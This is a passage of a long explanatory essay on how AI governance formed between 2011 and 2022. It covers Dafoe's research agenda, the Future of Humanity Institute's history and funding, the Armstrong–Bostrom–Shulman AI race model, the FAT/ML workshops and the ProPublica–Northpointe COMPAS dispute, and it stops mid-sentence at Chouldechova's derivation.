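# AI governance before generative AI: how the policy field formed in the 2010s and why mainstream policy took it up slowly

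## What AI governance meant before generative AI

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, institutions and laws by which people make and carry out decisions about building and using artificial intelligence. The field formed between about 2011 and 2020, when a few research groups, campaigners, companies and officials began to ask how societies should govern AI. By the end of the decade they had founded institutes, started conferences and published many sets of principles, and dozens of governments were working on national strategies. There were few binding rules, and public attention was low. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public, in November 2022. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI had caught the attention of only a few governments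 a decade earlier, and that it became a preoccupation for many after ChatGPT's release.

This contrast led to the common view that mainstream policy took up AI slowly. How accurate that view is depends on what counts as governance and which government one considers.

### Governance, safety and ethics

One early definition came from Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with large-scale risks. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda he first drafted in July 2017, defined the "AI governance problem" as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that the development and use of advanced AI go well. By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. Read strictly, the definition leaves out the software that banks, employers and police forces were already using.

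Dafoe later defined governance more broadly, giving the word two senses in the slides for a talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. In the descriptive sense, it means the processes people use to make and implement decisions, including norms and laws. In the normative sense, it means good processes of this kind, which are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter by Dafoe (2022), keeps both senses, applies them to AI in general and adds that governance is much more than the acts of governments. The distinction clears up a frequent confusion. Someone who complains that AI had no governance in 2016 may mean that there were no rules or that the rules were bad, and different evidence would settle each claim.

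AI safety is the neighbouring technical field. In his agenda, Dafoe used "safety" for questions of how engineers build AI, and "governance" for the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. With a driverless car, for example, a safety researcher works on making it brake reliably for a pedestrian it has never seen before. Governance covers who must test the car before it goes on the road and who pays after a crash.

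AI ethics concerns what is right or fair, for instance whether the car's makers may impose a new risk on people who never agreed to it. Ethicists and safety researchers can see different problems in the same system. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to act as people intend. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, while ethicists treat it as a problem of justice.

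The philosopher Luciano Floridi separated ethics from governance in another way. Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, distinguished three things that people tended to run together: regulation, which is law; governance, which is the practice of setting policies, procedures and standards; and ethics, which is moral evaluation and can shape both. His example of the muddle was a "Data Science Ethical Framework" that he had helped to prepare for the British Cabinet Office in 2016. Many of its recommendations, he wrote, had nothing to do with ethics and were simply sensible management. (His "governance" is narrower than the usual sense in the AI literature, which takes in law as well.)

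Floridi also distinguished hard ethics, which helps to make or change the law, from soft ethics, which concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying existing law. He thought soft ethics worked best where the existing law was morally sound. His test case was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a detailed and enforceable statute. Most of the decade's AI principles had no comparable statute on AI to build on, which is one reason critics doubted their worth.

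The borders between these fields were never clear. Later researchers used the name "technical AI governance" for technical tools that help officials see where a rule is needed or enforce one (*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024). Safety and ethics researchers, though, had little to do with each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Their collection runs to July 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about the 2010s, but it fits the institutions of the time. The two main AI ethics conferences both date from 2018, and AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Dafoe argued in his 2022 chapter that the picture of two camps in conflict is often misplaced, because they need much of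 the same policy work. Even so, an official who asked AI researchers for advice in 2018 could have heard two quite different lists of concerns.

### What the technology could do

In 2011 Watson, a question-answering system from IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The following year a deep neural network, a program whose many layers learn patterns from examples, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies invested in the method for speech, translation and vision. The underlying ideas were decades old, but faster computers and more data had made them work. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. OpenAI trained a series of models, called GPT, to predict text. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) lists the first GPT in June 2018 with 117 million parameters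 (the adjustable numbers inside a network), GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion.

Capable generative models existed two and a half years before ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that human evaluators had difficulty telling the model's news articles from articles by people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-3 could perform tasks after seeing a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. But few people tried GPT-3. As late as June 2022, *Romantic-Computing* (2022), a study of machine-written poetry, described it as not yet fully released. Using the model for that study required applying for a key, a code that lets a program send requests to the model. This does not show how many people used GPT-3, but such an obstacle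 keeps out nearly everyone except programmers and the curious.

The public used search, route-finding and voice recognition daily, mostly without thinking of them as AI. Governance debates before 2020 were largely about systems that ranked, predicted, recognised or steered. A smaller debate was about machines that did not exist yet.

### From discussion to binding rule

An issue can move into policy in several steps. Experts discuss it, and a government or parliament publishes a report. A national strategy follows, with priorities and sometimes money. Governments, companies or international bodies then agree on principles that nobody is legally bound to follow, a form of "soft law". A legislature or agency makes a binding rule. Finally, the issue gains public salience, which means that ordinary people notice it and politicians expect them to care.

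Political scientists divide the same process into broader stages. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) distinguishes agenda-setting, in which some problems get officials' attention and others don't, from adoption, in which a government formally selects one policy from the alternatives. Much of the research he reviews concerns issues that received attention but never led to a law. Policies that are adopted can still fail during implementation.

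AI had moved some way along this scale by 2020. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, counted more than 30 countries that had begun to discuss a national strategy by 2020 and 17 that were already carrying one out. In the twelve strategies she studied closely, approaches based on ethics were more common than those based on rules. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, likewise found dozens of countries with preliminary strategies but relatively few with formal regulation, and concluded that AI policy was still at the agenda-setting stage. He also cited forecasts that the 2020s would be a busy decade for policymaking, though not necessarily for binding rules. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes most of the preceding decade in Western democracies as an era of soft law and "AI ethics", and cites the legal scholars Gutierrez and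 Marchant, who predicted in 2021 that soft law would dominate for the foreseeable future. The European Commission proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021.

The steps also came out of order. Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011, years before the United States had a national AI strategy. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, which, as Radu points out, gave people a right to obtain information about the logic of an algorithm that processes their data. The EU's voluntary ethics guidelines for AI came three years later. Canada had a national AI strategy in 2017 but no general AI statute.

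Whether policy was "slow" therefore depends on the step, the place, and the standard of comparison, which could be the speed of the technology, how quickly policy took up earlier technologies, or the hopes of the people pressing for action. A subject is "marginal" when it gets little attention and few resources, and it can be marginal in a legislature while an agency is writing rules on it.

### "De facto" AI policy

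*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson 2016) was the most direct challenge to the idea that AI was ungoverned. Miles Brundage was then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and Joanna Bryson was an AI researcher at the University of Bath. They were answering people who thought AI policy was premature. Andrew McAfee, co-author of a best-selling book on automation, had written that "it's way too early for explicit AI policy", and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had told the BBC much the same about regulation. Those who held this view thought that AI was at an early stage and that clumsy rules might block its benefits.

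Brundage and Bryson argued that AI was already in commercial use, running the search results and advertisements on which Alphabet, Google's parent, had built its fortune. They also argued that policy includes more than restrictions, since governments also fund research and set standards that let companies work together. Governments had been making such decisions about AI for decades. Brundage and Bryson called these decisions, taken together, de facto AI policy, a patchwork that few people had ever looked at as a whole.

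They sorted the patchwork into three kinds:

- **Direct AI policy** is aimed at AI-based technology. It included federal research money, much of it from defence and intelligence agencies; state laws on testing driverless cars; a reply from the US Department of Transportation to Alphabet, accepting that an autonomous system could count as the driver; rules on drones; and the Pentagon's statements on autonomous weapons. Brundage and Bryson put privacy rules here as well, since modern AI depends on large sets of data.
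- **Indirect AI policy** has another purpose but changes what gets built. Patent law, liability law, tax credits for research and science education all belong here, and so does the minimum wage, which alters the return on automating a job.
- **AI-relevant policy** hardly affects AI at all, but its makers ought to take AI into account. Examples are schooling, health care and urban planning, where decisions last for decades.

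Export controls, which the article leaves out, fit the same pattern. Schiff lists them among the ordinary tools of innovation policy.

The direct policies are the strongest evidence, because a company that wanted to put a driverless car on an American road in 2016, or to process Europeans' personal data, faced legal requirements. Indirect policy is weaker evidence because the category is so broad that almost any industry could claim to have one. The last category adds little, since by definition those policies barely affect AI.

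Yet Brundage and Bryson did not consider the patchwork much of a system. They wrote that only a few of its pieces were explicitly about AI, and that there had been no substantial effort to improve the US government's capacity to govern AI. They gave the example of the Department of Transportation, which had to ask NASA to help examine Toyota's control software after drivers reported that their cars were accelerating on their own. They proposed a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, extending an idea of the legal scholar Ryan Calo, along with more civilian research funding and a public service to help charities, small firms and local governments use AI.

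Some binding rules applied to AI throughout the 2010s, but AI lacked the other features of a mainstream policy issue. Above all, legislators and senior ministers did not pay regular attention to AI as a subject in its own right, and no agency had the staff to deal with it.

### Timeline, 2011 to 2022

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Watson wins *Jeopardy!*. Nevada passes a law on driverless cars. |
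| 2012 | A deep neural network wins a leading image-recognition contest. The Pentagon issues a directive on autonomy in weapons. |
| 2014 | Governments begin expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Calo proposes a Federal Robotics Commission. |
| 2015 | The EU's data protection supervisor sets up an Ethics Advisory Group. |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March). The EU adopts the GDPR (April). The White House holds public workshops on AI. South Korea publishes a sector-specific AI strategy. Large technology companies found the Partnership on AI. |
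| 2017 | The European Parliament passes a non-binding resolution on robotics (February). Canada releases the first comprehensive national AI strategy (March). |
| 2018 | The two main AI ethics conferences meet for the first time. The GDPR takes effect (May). Dafoe publishes his research agenda (August). |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 (February). An EU expert group issues ethics guidelines (April). Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopt AI principles (May). |
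| 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (May). Fifteen founding members launch the Global Partnership on AI (June). |
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act (April). UNESCO's member states adopt a recommendation on AI ethics (November). |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November). |

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can explain the pace of these events. Participants' accounts are the best guide to what people believed and wanted, but they come from those who stayed in the field and have reason to think it mattered. Official records establish dates and wording but seldom show why a minister acted. In content analysis, researchers code documents for the topics they contain and count the results. Schiff did this for 63 American federal documents from 2016 to 2020, but the problems officials wrote down may differ from those they worked on. The selection of documents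 matters too, since Radu could include only strategies available in English or in official translation. Surveys measure opinion at one date and are sensitive to wording, while counts of news stories or speeches measure attention but not its effects. A case study can follow one proposal from its first draft to its adoption or defeat, but it reveals little about other proposals. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT comes nearest to a test of whether policy had been slow because AI lacked public visibility, but the EU had already proposed its law nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared.

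## Participants' accounts: researchers concerned with advanced AI

Much of the early thinking about how to govern advanced AI came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years. Its fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by a long-standing member who called the text an epitaph and a kind of oral history, and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg wrote it as the institute closed, when world leaders had begun to take seriously a subject that, he recalled, people used to sneer at. At such a moment, it is tempting to portray the institute's members as pioneers who were proved right, so his judgements need more checking than the sums of money he reports.

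FHI's early staff, three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, with European Union funding. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among the attendees. FHI then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

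The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director, and the centre's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls FHI a sister organisation. Given these ties, CSER and FHI can hardly count as having discovered the same problem independently.

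Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. It built on claims in earlier FHI papers that a highly intelligent system need not have good aims and that dangerous behaviour is common unless designers take steps to prevent it. Dafoe, a political scientist who later led FHI's work on governance, thought the book greatly raised awareness of the dangers, though he gave AlphaGo much of the credit for convincing people that powerful AI was possible.

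### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose best-known member is the physicist Max Tegmark, brought these researchers together with the people building AI. It held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no media and let nobody share a speaker's words without permission. The Cambridge centre helped to organise the meeting and Tallinn paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre. Bostrom spoke on research into the safety of superintelligence, but the talks also covered more immediate concerns. A note by the Future of Humanity Institute mentions that Michael Osborne presented his work with Carl Frey on automation and jobs.

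The meeting led to an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, among them the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but not for legislation. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme. The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced the donation and listed the many news outlets that had covered the letter.

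Two years later, from 5 to 8 January 2017, the same institute gathered more than 100 people at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how its staff prepared for the meeting. They read reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and tried to reduce the list to principles. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and about 3,900 other people signed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The principles were an early example of soft law on AI, preceding those the OECD adopted in 2019.

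Nearly everything known about the Puerto Rico meeting comes from people who were there, because the organisers kept reporters out. Reporters covered the letter and the donation but could not cover the arguments. Memory is also unreliable on details. For example, a caption in Sandberg's history dates a group photograph from Puerto Rico to January 2016, a year too late. Asilomar has at least one record from a body that had no part in the event, the California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). The resolution lists all the principles, but it came six years after the meeting, which it describes in a single sentence.

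### Money and people

In 2017 FHI set up a Governance of AI Program under Dafoe, then an assistant professor at Yale. The program became the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) the following year. By then FHI, after years of being short of money, had more than it could use. The table lists the main grants to the whole institute, as Sandberg reports them.

| Years | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
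| 2006–2012 | James Martin 21st Century School, Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million |
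| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, an American foundation | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Oxford's Martin School, Amlin and the private donors together gave a little over £4 million in about a decade. The 2018 grant was roughly three times as large. Not all the earlier money went to AI, because Amlin paid for a study of whether insurers who share the same catastrophe models could all be wrong at once.

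FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before Covid-19, but they also worked on pandemics, population ethics and the far future of civilisation. The governance group, GovAI, eventually became FHI's largest team. In its annual report for 2018, it counted only five full-time researchers, supported by project managers and a network of affiliates. Dafoe told an interviewer in May of that year that "almost a dozen of us" were working on the problem, presumably including the affiliates. By either count, one of the main research groups on governing advanced AI was smaller than many university departments.

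Most of the £13.3 million was meant for hiring, but FHI struggled to hire. The faculty had few administrators to handle appointments, and in 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising at FHI. Even before the freeze, Sandberg writes, it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from a discipline other than philosophy, though the group needed lawyers and political scientists. One administrator worked out that it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Staff joked about making this a unit of measurement, "the Oxford". FHI employed researchers on contracts of two or three years, so during the freeze it lost people as their contracts ended and could not replace them. A large part of the grant remained unspent.

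Sandberg calls this suffocation but does not give the faculty's reasons for the freeze. He admits that FHI neglected university politics, sent messages that colleagues elsewhere in Oxford took badly, and kept its informal ways after outgrowing them. GovAI left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became an independent organisation. FHI closed in April 2024.

Canada published its AI strategy, and the European Parliament passed its robotics resolution, in the year the governance programme began. The group had hardly any staff yet, so it was not responsible for how quickly or slowly either took up AI policy.

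### Dafoe's research agenda

In his August 2018 agenda, Dafoe complained that leaders of governments and firms were by then asking for guidance on AI, while scholars gave the subject negligible attention. He wrote for people who already prioritized extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. He divided the field into three parts and compared them to the jobs involved in building a city.

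- **The technical landscape** corresponds to the price and strength of steel. Researchers ask what AI systems could do, when, and how hard it would be to make them safe.
- **AI politics** corresponds to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses. It covers unemployment, surveillance, trade, war and the danger of a race between companies or countries.
- **AI ideal governance** is the master plan. Researchers ask what institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and what values those institutions should serve.

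One question in the first part was how much warning anyone would get. Dafoe gave a toy example in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs, which one could think of as computing power, data and algorithms. If two inputs are at 1 and the third is at 0, progress is 0. If the third then rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. If AI works like this, a government that waits for visible results before preparing may find that they all arrive at once.

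He named four sources of catastrophe: dictatorships that AI makes almost impossible to overthrow; war between great powers; superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values; and a slow erosion of values as people give up things they care about to keep up with rivals. He treated these as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. Economists usually consider such harms a reason for public action. Yet the agenda gave ordinary regulation little space. The part on public opinion and regulation fits on one of its more than fifty pages, while international security has about seven.

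The group was also concerned about existing AI. In a careers podcast interview with Robert Wiblin (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world…*), Dafoe argued that the AI of 2018 was dangerous enough even if it never improved, because companies and states could still collect more data and install more sensors. He thought such AI could lead to mass unemployment, monopolies that no newcomer could challenge, and surveillance of whole populations. He also worried that better analysis of satellite images and sensor data might reveal the locations of nuclear-armed submarines, making each side less sure that it could strike back. Researchers who studied present harms shared the concern about surveillance and monopoly, although the two groups often argued about which problems should come first.

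### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the feared race mathematically five years before the agenda. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

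A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In an example with two teams where *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and then one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

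1. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, which here is ε. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, here *s*, so the gain is *s*ε.
2. Half the time it would have won anyway. In those cases it has only added a risk ε of disaster, so the cost is ε/2.
3. Gain and cost balance at *s* = 1/2. (In general, *s* = µ/*en*, up to a maximum of 1.) The chance of disaster is one half.

In the next case, both teams know both capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The other team can overtake by dropping its safety just below *s* − Δ, for an expected value of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), which is zero at full enmity. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*. If the two capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third. At full enmity, average safety is then one third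 and the chance of disaster is two thirds, so both teams are worse off than when they knew less.

The general formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster in this case and three variations on it.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
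| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column. So does a larger µ, which means that skill counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because then only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. The practical advice was to build trust, merge projects and favour lines of research in which haste brings little advantage.

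The 2013 paper's advice about information is its weakest part, because it assumes that teams choose once, at the start, that only one team wins, and that the trade-off between speed and safety is known. Later modellers changed these assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the stronger side more likely, but not certain, to win, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back, which counts against concluding from the 2013 paper that secrecy is safer.

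The model also includes no government to inspect or fine the teams, so it gave officials a reason to worry about races without showing what a law could do about them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) later extended the model with a windfall clause, a commitment by AI firms to share extraordinary profits, which could leave the losers of the race better off.

### The Malicious Use report

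The group's most widely noticed work in 2018 did not depend on assumptions about superhuman machines. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Miles Brundage as lead author, grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford. It surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI for attacks on computer systems, physical attacks, such as with drones, and political purposes such as surveillance and tailored propaganda. It also suggested ways to forecast, prevent and limit these harms. Brundage and the other contributors thought people had paid too little attention to deliberate misuse, compared with the many good uses of AI in fields such as translation and medical imaging.

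By GovAI's count, more than 50 news outlets covered the report, including the BBC and the *New York Times*. Dozens cited Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy, published the same year. So a lack of publicity doesn't explain why this work stayed out of legislation. The group quickly found an audience when it wrote about security and competition with China, subjects that editors and officials already understood.

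### Obstacles, and open doors

Researchers concerned with advanced AI remember being laughed at. Sandberg writes that many of FHI's topics once drew "sneers of derision". Nathan Labenz, hosting a talk by Dafoe in Boston in 2017, recalled that seven to ten years earlier the subject had been "extremely fringe" and that only weirdos had seemed willing to discuss it. In an interview published in 2018, Dafoe told a second-hand story, consistent with these accounts, about a doctoral student and a supervisor who ran into each other at the Puerto Rico conference. Neither had known that the other was interested in AI safety.

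By 2017 professional pressures were a bigger obstacle than ridicule. Dafoe said that none of the doctoral students who heard him at political science workshops thought the topic was crazy, but they worked in a discipline that rewards research with data, and there are no data on the future. When he presented at Yale, someone asked, "How will you be empirical about this?" FHI had met the same problem with funders, who prefer subjects with a track record and a clear disciplinary home. In years when it was short of money, it took on less relevant projects to cover its costs.

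Work on governance also started later than work on safety. People at Asilomar remarked that work on AI strategy, as they called it, was where safety research had been two years before. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said AI researchers had noticed the problem first because they could see it from their own work, while social scientists and policymakers were further away from it.

Some of the delay was deliberate. Sandberg said FHI usually showed that a neglected question could be studied, attracted good people to it, and approached outsiders once there were insights worth passing on. When a member of the Boston audience asked in 2017 what a governance board for AI might look like, Dafoe replied that he had no prescription yet, so his talk gave legislators no proposal to vote on. He did think any such body should have a written constitution, enough openness for outsiders to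 check on it, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders. He described the Partnership on AI, the companies' own association, as the place where governance was happening at the time, and expected governments to get more involved "at some point".

Yet officials did listen. Two FHI researchers contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. In 2018 Dafoe appeared before the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Bostrom attended a technology summit convened by the French president. Sandberg names eight members of FHI whom the British parliament invited to present, but he gives no dates, and at least two of them worked on biological threats. The list is evidence that FHI researchers had access to politicians, but not that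 any politicians acted on what they heard.

In 2017 Dafoe thought that many people in government were likely to dismiss the subject, since official reports treated superintelligence as too far off to need attention. He recalled that President Obama, when asked about it, had paused and then said that his advisers did not find it pressing. A year later, however, Dafoe wrote that leaders wanted guidance. They may have wanted it about drones, jobs and China, and thought that superintelligence could wait. On this reading, a shortage of people and finished proposals held the field back more than officials' unwillingness to listen did.

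### How outsiders describe the field

Dafoe's interviewers were hardly neutral, since the Boston talk was at an effective altruism conference and the podcast came from an organisation that encouraged its listeners to go into this kind of work. Outsiders' accounts mostly concern the community's habits rather than the events of 2011 to 2018. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that recruitment and research in this community strengthened each other. Members learned of the problem from the same books and web forums, took career advice from the same organisations, and produced forecasts and papers that drew in the next recruits. On that view, agreement among insiders about the importance of advanced AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed were less likely to join. Much of the influence it describes dates from 2022 or later, so the study is a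 better guide to how the community worked than to how it began.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalist's critique, makes the related point that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities avoided academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Sandberg saw mainly the benefits, and listed FHI's indifference to credentials and mainstream acceptance among the reasons for its success, though he also regretted its poor relations with the rest of Oxford.

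Because of this insularity, officials outside the network could not read much of the field's research. In 2017 Dafoe told his audience that researchers had done a lot of thinking about AI strategy but had not made it public. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later review of the literature, warns that a significant portion of the field's key work is still unpublished, and estimates that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the research on many questions. It also found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, so an official who read the published work would have learned more about why advanced AI might be dangerous than about what to put in a bill.

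## Founding records: researchers and bodies concerned with AI already in use

In December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference on advanced AI, people from computer science, law and policy met in Montreal to discuss software that companies and police forces were already using. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the one-day workshop, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), as part of a large machine-learning conference. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who attended, described it in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe. She wrote that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else seemed to be looking at them.

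The 2014 NeurIPS workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* was, according to its announcement, a response to a review of "big data" that President Obama had called for at the start of the year. The review warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to, and asked for more research and technical expertise. On this subject, at least, the White House was asking for help before the researchers had a conference of their own.

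Several institutes followed. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, founded Data & Society in New York in 2014 with start-up money from the company. That March, it co-hosted one of the public events for the White House review. In July 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google ran a symposium called AI Now as one of the White House's workshops on AI. In 2017 they turned it into an institute at New York University. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask.

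The first FAT* Conference met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018. It grew out of FAT/ML and similar workshops and later took the name FAccT. FAT/ML also continued, and it invited policymakers as well as researchers to its fifth meeting, in Stockholm that July.

### The COMPAS risk score

Journalists produced the study that did most to bring this work to public notice. In May 2016, the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which examined COMPAS, a score that courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The company Northpointe calculated the score from 137 questions, none of them about race, and kept the formula secret.

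One defendant in the story, Paul Zilly, had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer agreed on a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After one of the score's creators testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, the judge cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

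ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The main comparison covered 7,214 people. The reporters counted any score above 4 out of 10 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

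| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants, because its mistakes harmed them more often and favoured white defendants more often. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. Its *Response to ProPublica* argued that the reporters had ignored the different rates in the first row.

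The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also objected to ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they said they were not endorsing COMPAS or its use in sentencing. They criticised ProPublica for testing the score on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had developed it for people on probation and parole. They also wrote that ProPublica had ignored accepted standards for detecting bias in tests, merged the medium and high categories, and read too much into a borderline statistical result. In their own analysis, new arrests rose with the risk category at similar rates for both races. Among those rated high risk, 73 per cent of white and 75 per cent of Black defendants were arrested again.

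The gap remained when ProPublica counted only the top category as high risk, so merging the categories did not create it. By that measure, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The objection about people awaiting trial is a sounder criticism of Broward County, which was using the score on those people, than of ProPublica.

The data contained errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledged a fault in four of 10,985 records in one analysis, and said it changed nothing. Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified a bigger error. The reporters were right to exclude people they could not follow for two years, but they kept 998 such people who had already been arrested again. This raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, so the first row of the table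 is too high. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the second row includes only people with no new arrest and is unaffected, and the third hardly changes.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records, but this claim is less certain. Statisticians later reconstructed part of the secret formula and found that the score did not necessarily depend on race once they allowed for a more complicated effect of age.

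### Why the two sides could not both have their way

Within months, mathematicians and computer scientists showed that Northpointe and ProPublica were asking for things that cannot generally go together. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relationship from four quantities:

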